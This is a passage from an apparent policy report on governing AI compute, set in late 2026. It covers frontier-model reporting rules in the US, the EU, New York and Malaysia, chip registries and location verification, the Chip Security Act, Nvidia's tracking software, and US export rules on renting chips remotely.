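The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, asked BIS to go further in its comment, Chaudhry (2024), *Request for Comment on BIS Rule*. It proposed a registry of large chip holdings, broader quarterly reports that would give a truer picture of red-teaming and safety practices, and a confidential channel for employees to tell the government what their company had left out. The registry would have filled the gap described above, because it would track hardware whether or not anyone declared a training run.

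The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, preferred measuring what a model can do rather than how much compute is used to train it. This preference has merit, but BIS could not have used a capability measure to learn of a training run before it started. Capability measures are better suited to later reports, and Representative Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, a 2026 House bill, uses them. According to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, the Commerce Department would designate models by capability, and their developers would have seven days to report discoveries such as stolen weights or a model's ability to attack critical infrastructure.

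Other critics doubted that BIS had the legal authority to require these reports. BIS relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the President demand information for studies of whether American industry can support national defence. It therefore tied each question to military need. BIS argued that the armed forces would depend on products containing these models, so the government had to know how many companies could build them and whether the models were reliable and hard to sabotage.

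This reasoning plainly fits the question of whether an enemy could disable the model inside a weapon, which is a matter of defence supply. The link is much weaker for the question of whether a commercial chatbot could help a stranger make a pathogen. BIS tied that question to defence by arguing that the government must prepare the defence industry for hostile use of such models. No court had settled whether this reasoning was valid when Trump revoked the order. A new reporting law from Congress would not need to rely on the 1950 Act.

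### What an official could do with a report

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) presented the rule as a way to understand the capabilities and security of the most advanced systems. Officials could use that knowledge before a catastrophe. If they learned of a planned training run, they could arrange for government experts to test the model before release. If a company's tests showed that its model was good at finding flaws in widely used software, the government could warn the software's maintainers. If several companies described how they protect their weights, officials could identify the company with the weakest protection and tell it about current threats.

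However, the proposed rule gave BIS no power to delay a run, and the details of a run might reach it only after training had ended. Suppose a company decided in late April to begin a 100-day run on 1 May. Its next report would be due on 15 July. If BIS sent its questions the same day, the detailed answers could arrive as late as 14 August, five days after the run ended. Most runs of this size take longer to plan, so BIS would usually hear earlier, but quarterly reporting would not guarantee this.

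A government could draw wrong conclusions even from a truthful report. Red-team results cover only the tests a company chose to run, so a lack of alarming results may only mean that the testing was not thorough. A cluster report gives the cluster's capacity but not how it is used. At 40% utilisation, a cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second could complete about twelve runs of 10²⁶ operations in a year, or be used all year to answer customers' questions. The report would not identify those customers, so the cloud company would have to check who they are.

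The government also would not learn from these reports about attackers who use or steal someone else's model. The reports would mainly help it learn early which dangerous capabilities exist and how well the owners guard the models that have them.

### Duties elsewhere and the 2026 bills

Other governments have chosen different people to report and different things to count. The table gives the position in early December 2026.

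| Measure | Who reports | Trigger | What they report | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US proposed rule (2024) | Developers and cluster owners | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²⁰ per second | Plans, weight security, red-team results | Never took effect |
| EU AI Act | Developers | 10²⁵ FLOP | That a model has reached or will reach the threshold | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers | 10²⁶ operations | Identity, contacts, ownership | In force from 1 January 2027 |
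| US FRONTIER Act | Large developers | 10²⁶ operations and a size test | Registration, audit results, safety incidents | Bill in the House |
| Malaysian plan | Data centres | Chips under US export controls | Number of chips, location, power use | Bill expected in 2027 |

The simplest reporting duty is in the EU's AI Act, which requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, or of learning that it will. The Act presumes that such a model poses systemic risk, though the developer may argue otherwise. The duty covers companies that put models on the European market, wherever they are based. Owners of computing clusters have no equivalent duty under the Act.

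New York will keep something closer to a register of companies. Governor Hochul signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to a law firm's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The risk-management publisher IRMI gives the law's threshold as 10²⁶ operations. The Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* says that a large developer must file a statement with the Department of Financial Services before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, and must share the cost of running the filing system. Officials can use the statement to find out whom to contact, but it does not cover the developer's next training run or its hardware.

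Malaysia's plan comes closest to a national registry of clusters, though its purpose is to stop companies from importing restricted chips and sending them on to China. Under the plan, which trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani announced on 12 November 2026, companies planning data centres would disclose who operates them, where they are and how many graphics processors the companies import (bdnews24, *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use*, 2026). Johari later limited the requirement to processors under US export controls (The Straits Times, *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule*, 2026).

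The change would be considerable for Malaysia, which does not require a licence to import AI chips or make data centres name their end users. Since July 2025 it has required permits to export US-made AI chips, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. Some operators may be unable to answer the new questions. Colocation companies, for example, rent out space and power for other people's machines and often know little about who ultimately uses them.

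The plan also covers electricity use, which is a weak check on the number of chips. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* notes that an H100 is rated at 700 watts and the newer B200 at 1,000, but that neither necessarily draws its rated power in use. At those ratings, ten megawatts could supply about 14,300 H100s or 10,000 B200s, before counting cooling and other equipment. Officials would still have reason to inspect a site that declared 10,000 chips and drew almost no power, but they would have to count the chips in person to confirm the number.

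The U.S. Congress has returned to the subject but has not passed any legislation on it. The text of S. 5616, a Senate bill from the last Congress, reused 10²⁰ operations per second to define a "covered data center". Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a later bill that would have the Energy Department evaluate models above 10²⁶ operations.

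The FRONTIER Act is the closest to a revival. Representative Obernolte, a Republican, wrote it with the Democrat Lori Trahan. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes a public registry kept by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. A developer would have to register if it had trained a model above the compute threshold, had revenues above $50 million, and had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. Developers would also have to report stolen weights and other serious incidents. Unlike the 2024 rule, the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The summary lists no reporting duty for owners of clusters.

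Senator Warner has proposed a separate disclosure duty for data centres. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes it as covering emissions, energy and water, so it would not give officials a list of chips.

The FRONTIER Act may still change substantially. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that Trahan is reworking it and may proceed without Obernolte. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on which competing ideas could become law.

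### Splitting, concealment and leaks

A developer could try to avoid reporting by dividing the work into stages. Suppose it used 7 × 10²⁵ operations for pre-training and 4 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning. The total exceeds 10²⁶, but neither stage does. The 2024 proposal counted both as training, but its trigger was a single "training run", and it did not state that separate stages must be added together. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, does count the original run together with any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification. It also appears to cover a company that takes another developer's model and adds enough training to cross the threshold.

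If a developer split a training run among distant sites, the slow links between them could keep the hardware from counting as one cluster. The developer would still have to report the run, because that duty depends on the total number of operations, wherever they take place.

A company could also fail to report. A well-known developer's employees might reveal the omission, but an unfamiliar company using rented hardware would be harder to catch. Under the Defense Production Act, the penalty for wilfully withholding information is a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both, and the fine is trivial compared with the cost of a $125 million run. The FRONTIER Act would allow civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. Large fines work only if someone can discover the omission, which is the best argument for the Future of Life Institute's registry and workers' channel, and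 for technical checks on the chips.

More honest reporting makes leaks more damaging. A full set of reports would show a thief where the large clusters are, who holds the most capable weights and how each company protects them. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to store it. The 1950 Act forbids officials to publish such information unless the President decides that withholding it would harm national defence, but that does not stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing it. A LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, points out that the Act's new Under Secretary would also receive unredacted versions of documents that companies redact for the public.

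Governments can reduce this danger by collecting less. The first notice of a run needs to include only the company's name, an approximate size and a date, and the 2024 proposal separated that notice from the detailed answers. Officials could inspect descriptions of security at the company's premises and keep no copy. This would make it somewhat harder to compare companies, but a thief who broke into the government's files would learn little beyond what the companies had already announced.

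## How can a government tell where an AI chip is?

Reports from cluster owners are only reliable if the owners are honest, and a domestic reporting duty no longer covers a chip once someone resells it abroad. To track chips across borders, a government can require a record of every transfer, send inspectors, or make each chip take part in a test of its location. Most work on these methods comes from export control. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and the sponsors of the current proposals mainly want to catch smugglers.

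### Records and inspections

With a chip registry, officials can look up who should hold a given chip, or add up how many chips one company holds across several countries. The registry becomes inaccurate as soon as one holder lies or stops reporting, and a reseller with no business in the United States has less to fear from ignoring an American rule.

According to Lowyat.NET's *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*, Bloomberg recently reported finding servers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre. The server maker Gigabyte then confirmed that it had shipped them to a Malaysian customer, which it did not name. Gigabyte's records identified the first buyer, but a registry would have needed an honest report of every later transfer to show how the servers reached Shanghai.

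An inspector can often check whether chips are at their recorded location by examining only a sample. If 10% of the chips that a site declares are missing, a random sample of 50 has a 99.5% chance of including at least one missing chip (1 − 0.9⁵⁰). If only 1% are missing, the chance falls to about 40%. The inspector has to choose the sample and read each chip's identity electronically, since anyone can move a label to another chip.

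The owner can also borrow chips from another site for the day of an audit. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) objects for this reason to the "periodic" audits in a US bill, and argues that some visits should be random or at very short notice, as in nuclear inspections. Rehman disclaims legal expertise, but this point does not require it.

Inspections are also expensive for an agency with few staff. The Tom's Hardware article *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* mentions a US Senate finding that BIS badly lacked resources and relied on chipmakers' voluntary compliance.

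### How a chip can prove that it is nearby

Location verification replaces most of the visits with a timed exchange of messages. It works as follows:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret cryptographic key and records a matching public key. Anyone with the public key can check the chip's signatures, but only the secret key can produce them.
2. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a new random number and starts a clock.
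3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends back the result.
4. The server stops the clock and checks the signature.

Because the number is new each time, no one can prepare the answer in advance. The signature shows which chip replied, and the delay limits how far away it can be:

d ≤ v × t ÷ 2

Here d is the distance, v is the speed of the signal and t is the time for the round trip. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so if a reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 200 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km of the server.

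The chip will usually be much closer than that, because signing takes time, cables seldom run straight, and network equipment adds delays. A dishonest owner can add more delay but cannot make a signal travel faster than physics allows, so a quick reply is good evidence that the chip is near. A slow reply is only weak evidence that it is far away. Radio links carry signals faster than fibre, at about 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious official would take a 10-millisecond reply to mean that the chip is within 1,500 km.

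Suppose a company in southern Malaysia says it holds 10,000 chips, and the landmark server is in Singapore. A 10-millisecond reply rules out China, even if the owner has a radio link, because Hainan, the nearest large part of China, is about 2,000 km from Singapore. The test is far less useful in Hanoi, which is about 150 km from the Chinese border. A server there would need a reply within 1.5 milliseconds to rule out China, or 1 millisecond if radio is possible, and signing and network delays could take up most of that time. Servers in several places can narrow the area, because the chip must be within range of each one, but they cannot remove the delay at the chip's end.

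### Keys, servers and silent chips

The method depends on the secret key staying inside the chip. Someone who extracted the key could put it in another device near the server, and that device would answer in the chip's place while the chip was used elsewhere. If every chip has its own key, a smuggler has to extract each one separately, unless a design flaw exposes them all.

The server must also be where officials believe it is, and its operator must report the times honestly. A chipmaker has a reason not to report missing chips if each report loses it a customer. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) therefore recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the servers. It also recommends that a single body keep track of where each chip should be, however many times the chip changes hands. Location verification needs at least a basic registry, because a chip's measured location has to be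 compared with a reliable record of where it should be.

The simplest way for a smuggler to evade the test is to disconnect the chip. Officials then know that it has stopped responding, but not where it went. Honest owners' chips also stop responding during repairs and network faults. If a million exported chips took part and 1% failed to respond in a given month for innocent reasons, officials would have 10,000 cases to explain. They could focus inspections on customers with many unresponsive chips at once.

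CSET compared the available methods on accuracy, security, and whether officials can verify the results and repeat the check. It preferred timed messages, with inspections to follow up leads, over inventory software, video inspections, and having owners mail in chips for examination. It expected timed messages to cost less than inspections as the number of chips grows, but concluded that they have significant shortcomings that had received too little attention.

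| Method | What it can establish | Where it is weakest |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who should hold each chip | A holder lies or stops reporting |
| Physical inspection | Which chips are in a building that day | Few inspectors, owners with time to prepare |
| Location verification | That a chip with the right key is within a certain distance | Silent chips, extracted keys, sites near a border |

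### How many chips do smugglers move?

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The width of that range matters because the 100-day training run calculated earlier needs about 29,000 H100s. The low figure would not supply one such run, while the median would supply almost five at once, if the chips were comparable and one developer had them all. CSET says chips indisputably reach China without authorisation, but the exact volume is unknown.

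Some of the smuggling schemes alleged in court are large. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports, from a congressional committee's release, that the US Justice Department brought charges in November 2025 over chips allegedly sent to China through countries such as Thailand and Malaysia. In March 2026, it charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips. At an assumed $35,000 for each chip and its share of the server, $1 billion would buy about 29,000 chips, enough for the example run. Stocktwits' *Nvidia’s China Shipments Hit New Hurdle As US Imposes Security Review* reports that prosecutors in Texas also charged two businessmen with trafficking Nvidia parts, including H200 chips, to China and elsewhere. These are only charges, and they don't show how many cases prosecutors miss.

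The most politically influential allegations concern Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys from Nvidia. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) cites an NBC News report that US authorities are criminally investigating whether Megaspeed smuggled chips to China. Megaspeed says it complies with export law and will cooperate. The published accounts do not establish that it smuggled anything.

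Nvidia has moved to a weaker claim about chip smuggling. The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track* recounts that in spring 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters there was "no evidence" of smuggling. By October 2026, according to Infobae, the company was describing the diversion that authorities and journalists had found as "a drop in the ocean" beside the computing capacity China already had. The later claim doesn't cover diversion that went undetected.

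### The Chip Security Act

Eight members of the US House of Representatives from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act on 15 May 2025. The bill would require chipmakers to equip chips with location-verification technology before exporting them, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). One sponsor, Democrat Bill Foster, is a former particle physicist who has designed chips.

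The bill became more flexible and slower as it moved through the House. A July 2025 draft published by the House Rules Committee already counted periodic on-site audits as a "chip security mechanism", alongside software and hardware. On 26 March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised text by 42 votes to none, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. Rehman compares its deadlines with those of the original:

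| Duty | May 2025 text | March 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Require a security mechanism for exported chips | 180 days after enactment | 1 year |
| Require reports of suspected diversion or tampering | 180 days | 1 year |
| Finish a study of stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years |
| Require the stronger mechanisms | Mandatory if suitable | Optional, up to 2 years after the study |

If the bill became law in December 2026 with these deadlines, the first requirement could come as late as December 2027 and stronger mechanisms as late as about the end of 2030. The Commerce Department could act sooner.

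Under the March text of the bill, the Secretary of Commerce would have to require some mechanism that can reliably verify whether someone has illegally diverted a chip, as far as is practicable. News reports often say that the bill would make companies track their chips, but audits or inventories would qualify, so the department could comply without using timed messages. If a mechanism still failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted after a reasonable time for repairs, the company would have to tell BIS. The text would also allow, but not require, the department to record the location and end user of every exported advanced chip, which would create a chip registry across borders.

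The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the government would spend $12 million from 2026 to 2031, if Congress provides the money. That would fund only a modest programme. The estimate leaves out spending by chipmakers and their customers, which is likely to be larger.

Support for the bill grew in November 2026, after reports about ties between Huang and a Megaspeed executive. Huang resigned, and Nvidia's board reinstated him eleven days later. *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO* (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, 2026) reports that the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee called for the bill's passage, and that the incoming Democratic speaker of the House wanted "ironclad" measures on AI technology in the annual defence bill.

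On 3 December, the last congressional leader whose consent was needed agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to that bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, according to the Bloomberg reporter Eastland. Her sources said that the Act had "minimal changes" and would have the Commerce Department require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Congressional leaders had not yet published the final text, and neither chamber had voted on it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Act's chances are good. Until the text is published, it is uncertain what deadlines the Act will set and whether it will keep the optional registry.

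### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

In December 2025, Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that helps data-centre operators monitor the health of their chips. According to PC Guide, it also estimates a chip's location from the delay between the chip and Nvidia's servers, reportedly about as accurately as looking up an internet address. Nvidia described it in a post as optional software that the customer installs. TechSpot adds that it can only monitor chips, not switch them off.

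On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI hardware) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. These customers would use the tool to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits, and Nvidia would continue its own checks at customers' sites. The company said that the tool covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips, which is about the same as CNAS's median estimate of the number smuggled in a single year.

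Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026) reports that the rule's start date and the chip generations it covers are unknown. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* found no stated penalty for refusing. The announcement names only neoclouds, so a company that buys servers for its own use appears to fall outside the rule.

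The chip's generation matters because of attestation, a device's cryptographically signed statement about its identity or what it is running. Nvidia's technical guide *RPM Installation* says the tool supports attestation only on Blackwell and newer chips. On the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, the tool runs without attestation, so an auditor has to place more trust in software on a machine that the customer controls. The software may still help an honest cloud company show its compliance, but a smuggler has every reason not to install it.

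### Feasibility, backdoors and lost sales

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026 and called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions that tracking was feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) quotes him recalling their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". He has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account.

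Other evidence also suggests that tracking is feasible. Tom's Hardware cites two sources who say that Alphabet, Google's parent, uses something similar to locate its own AI chips, and CSET judged the cost feasible but not trivial. The objection that the method is untested is harder to dismiss. Alphabet controls its own data centres, and Fleet Intelligence works with customers who install it, so neither has shown that the method works when owners try to deceive it. CSET proposes letting companies try different methods first and having BIS decide later which to require.

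In August 2025, after some policymakers had suggested remote "kill switches" for exported chips, Export Compliance Daily (2025) quoted Nvidia as saying that these would give hackers a way in. Nvidia said that "there is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor".

This is a strong argument against a hidden control or a remote off switch, because anyone who captured the means to send the off command could disable data centres in many countries. It is much weaker against a published location check, which reports a chip's location and accepts no commands. The check would still add software that could contain flaws, and a central file of chip locations would attract spies. However, independent experts could examine the software, and the Act as drafted would not let officials disable a chip they found in the wrong place. Foster does want to go further, and Infobae reports that he plans a bill for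 2027 under which advanced chips would need a licence to operate and would have to verify it before connecting. Nvidia's warning applies much more strongly to that proposal.

China has treated tracking as a security threat. Its internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, after US lawmakers called for tracking. Nvidia replied that its products had no backdoors, and days later White House science adviser Michael Kratsios confirmed that the government was discussing changes to chips for "better location-tracking", as the Taipei Times (2025) reported. In November 2026, China's foreign ministry rejected the spying claims around Nvidia as baseless speculation, according to ynet's *מה אנבידיה לא מספרת*. The ministry's statement did not address the technical merits of the Chip Security Act.

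Such suspicion could cost American companies sales. The Information Technology Industry Council, another group Nvidia belongs to, argues that the Act and its companion bills could undermine US competitiveness, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access*. Supporters expect the opposite. According to the original bill, published by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, reliable checks could allow looser export controls and larger shipments to partner countries. Six companies that track sensitive shipments argued similarly in a letter described in Slashdot's *US Bill Would Mandate AI Chip Location Tracking to Thwart China*, though they stand to gain business from such a law.

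Nvidia has less revenue left to lose in China. Eastland reports that the company earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October, but has told investors to expect no revenue from China. Sales to Southeast Asia and the Gulf are a better test of whether tracking would drive buyers away, because buyers there may dislike American monitoring but have few equally good alternatives. No sales figures yet show whether they would leave.

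### States, terrorists and criminals

Tracking is most useful against a rival state that needs tens of thousands of chips. Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee that Chinese AI companies themselves describe the shortage of advanced chips as the main limit on their ambitions. A smuggler who supplies them has to move many chips from their declared locations, and each disappearance gives investigators a lead. Even if officials never recover the chips, they can refuse the next shipment to the same buyer.

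A state is also best able to defeat the method. It can pay specialists to extract keys, keep inspectors out of the data centre and pressure resellers. It can also use domestically made chips, which no American registry would list. Tracking can therefore make a large Chinese training programme slower and more expensive, but is unlikely to stop one.

Terrorists and criminals have much less need to smuggle chips. A single server with eight chips can run many open-weight models, and by the earlier calculation, training a specialised biological model would take about 29 H100s for 100 days. A group could buy that much hardware legally in a permitted country, and the chips would pass the location check. The March 2026 text covers only chips exported or transferred abroad, so it would not apply to a server that stayed in the United States.

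A registry that names end users could help somewhat more. Police could trace the sale of a seized server, and a large purchase by a known suspect might stand out. But orders for a few dozen chips are too common to arouse suspicion, and a suspect can use a front company. Anyone who rents chips avoids both the registry and the location check, since the hardware never leaves its declared data centre.

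## Who is using the chips, and for what?

A government has to learn who is renting AI chips from the companies that own them, because registries and location checks don't identify those customers. If it has rules about particular uses, it also has to check what the customers run.

### Know-your-customer checks

Banks have to verify who their customers are, find out who really owns a company that opens an account, and report suspicious transactions. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed similar duties for companies that rent out AI hardware. Their scheme has four parts:

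1. The government and the industry agree on an amount of rented compute above which checks apply, and revise it as frontier models grow.
2. The provider establishes who each customer above that amount is, including who owns it.
3. The provider keeps records and reports high-risk customers to the government.
4. The government builds up enough expertise to run the scheme, and persuades other countries to adopt similar checks so that customers can't avoid them by moving abroad.

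Egan and Heim saw an advantage in their scheme over export controls on chips, because a seller has little control over a chip after delivery, whereas a cloud company can limit a customer's compute and cut off access at any time. They did not claim that the scheme would address every risk from AI. Because of its high threshold, it would identify frontier developers but would not cover small customers, including a group that rented a few dozen chips to train a biological model.

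In January 2024, BIS proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of every foreign customer, regardless of size, and to record details such as names, addresses, sources of payment and internet addresses. Foreign resellers of their services would have had to do the same. A cloud company would also have had to tell the government when a foreign customer was training a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal drew on Biden's AI order and on President Trump's January 2021 order on foreign hackers who rent American servers. BIS had not issued a final rule when Biden left office.

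That proposal would have covered small foreign customers that Egan and Heim's scheme would not cover, but it would have required collecting personal data on a very large number of ordinary customers. A careful attacker could also have evaded it by using a stolen identity or an American front company.

Two measures from 2026 require less. A rule that the Federal Register (2026) published in January lets certain chips be sold to China if, among other conditions, the buyer has rigorous know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using them remotely. This leaves a company in China to police access on behalf of the US government. The Cloud Security Act, a House bill from June, would let cloud companies tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Voluntary reporting would help companies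 that already want to cooperate, but a company that preferred not to look into its customers could carry on as before.

### The November 2026 rule

The most demanding customer checks now in force come from export controls. In October 2023, BIS barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but the rule did not expressly mention renting. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, as data centres there supplied computing power to customers in China.

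The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, is aimed at the business of renting out compute. Its reasons for concern include more effective weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and cyberattacks that disrupt services.

A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to certain companies. These are companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in any of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. The Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese group is therefore treated as Chinese.

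Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips in a group. An H100 scores 15,832, which gives:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

These would fill 95 servers of eight chips each. National Law Review calculates that 334 of the newer B200s would also exceed the threshold, as would five racks of 72 B200s. At 40% utilisation, 758 H100s would supply in a year:

758 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (3.15 × 10⁷ seconds) ≈ 10²⁵ FLOP

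A customer just below the threshold could therefore train one model a year of the size that triggers the EU's AI Act, but would need about ten years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. Renting the chips at the price used earlier, $1.80 per chip-hour, would cost about $12 million a year. The same chips could perform 10²³ FLOP, the threshold for biological models in Biden's order, in less than four days.

The new threshold is lower than those in earlier rules. Biden's order required reports only from clusters equivalent to 50,000 or 100,000 H100s, depending on numerical precision. The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued in January 2025 and never enforced, would have let each customer import more than twice the new threshold every year without a licence.

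BIS counts all the compute that covered companies receive at one data centre or across "linked data centers", which are physically or digitally connected sites that share resources and work as a single whole. A provider therefore can't stay below the threshold by dividing a customer's work among its own connected sites, but a customer could still stay below it by renting from several unrelated companies.

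BIS also applies a second test, based on its reading of the 2023 rule. It says that chips are "for" a covered company if that company is the main remote user of the data centre, with more than 50% of its compute. The tests catch different cases:

| Data centre | Rented to a Chinese company | Above 12 million TPP? | Above 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 400 | No (6.3 million) | No |
| 1,000 H100s | 600 | No (9.5 million) | Yes |
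| 10,000 H100s | 1,000 | Yes (15.8 million) | No |

### What suppliers and data centres must find out

A chip supplier is now expected to obtain information from a foreign data centre about the centre's checks on its own customers, including whether anyone in a covered country directly or indirectly owns or controls any of them. BIS says this is meant to stop companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings and spin-offs.

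If the data centre can't or won't answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. This is probably the strongest part of the rule, because a supplier that asks no questions risks breaking the law, whereas under a reporting duty it would just have little to report. National Law Review (2026) adds that suppliers are expected to keep records of the checks. When they ship without a licence, they must also warn the recipient that a later change to a restricted use needs permission.

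The enquiries can extend to a customer's own clients. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) cites a passage in the rule's preamble about customers that are not themselves from covered countries. If such a customer trains models for a Chinese company, or provides models to one, the data centre's service to that customer can count under the rule. A Malaysian data centre that rents chips to an Indian start-up might therefore have to ask who the start-up's clients are, and it would have little means of checking the answer.

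The rule also applies to chips that are already abroad. If a data centre starts providing restricted access after receiving its chips, its owner or operator needs a licence, even if they had no part in importing the chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that foreign data centres run by American companies are not exempt.

Data centres that were already serving covered companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". BIS will decide applications case by case. WilmerHale points out that the rule does not define how much existing service is "significant" enough to need a licence, or identify the prohibition that the licence would lift.

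A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them, because BIS sees a high risk of diversion there. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. Each report must list the parties and their parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. BIS will get a partial chip registry for American companies in those five countries from these reports.

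### The dispute over legal authority

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS control exports of goods, software and technology. Someone who rents a chip over a network receives none of these. BIS concluded in January 2009 that providing computing capacity was outside its export rules and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

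More recent guidance seemed to give existing data centres some leeway. In June 2026, Holland & Knight (2026) quoted BIS as telling "bona fide" operators that, until further notice, its guidance did not require them to stop using advanced chips. BIS did not define "bona fide". In November, BIS stated that the 2023 rule had always covered exports for a data centre whose main remote user was a Chinese company, and it advised violators to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the claims about past deployments significant but contestable.

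BIS's case for the rule is strongest for new shipments. Export law has long allowed it to refuse a shipment because of what the recipient will do with the goods, and the new licence requirement works the same way, so BIS presents the rule as a "logical extension" of existing controls. The case is weaker for chips already in place, because BIS treats a change to a prohibited use as a "transfer (in-country)" even though the chip may stay in the same rack with the same owner while only the customer changes.

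BIS also weakened its own case by supporting the Remote Access Security Act, which would authorize the Commerce Department to restrict foreign adversaries' access to AI chips through cloud services. WilmerHale infers that BIS thought it needed a change in the law. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but the Senate had not by mid-November, according to Mint's *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers*. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reported in early December that several lawmakers wanted to add pending chip bills to the annual defence bill. If the bill does not become law before the new Congress begins in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

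The bill would remove most of the doubt about BIS's future power to control remote access, but it would not by itself prove that BIS already had that power in 2023. Companies that served Chinese customers in the meantime could therefore still dispute their liability.

WilmerHale sees evidence of a split between agencies in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which says the rule was written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

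Suppliers may change their behaviour before any court settles these questions. Mint cites a CNBC report that Nvidia has warned buyers about the bill and indicated that it would not sell to customers who rent more than 50% of their processors to Chinese companies. A data centre operator that depends on Nvidia has a strong reason to comply, even if it thinks BIS has exceeded its powers.

### Would a nationality test find a misuser?

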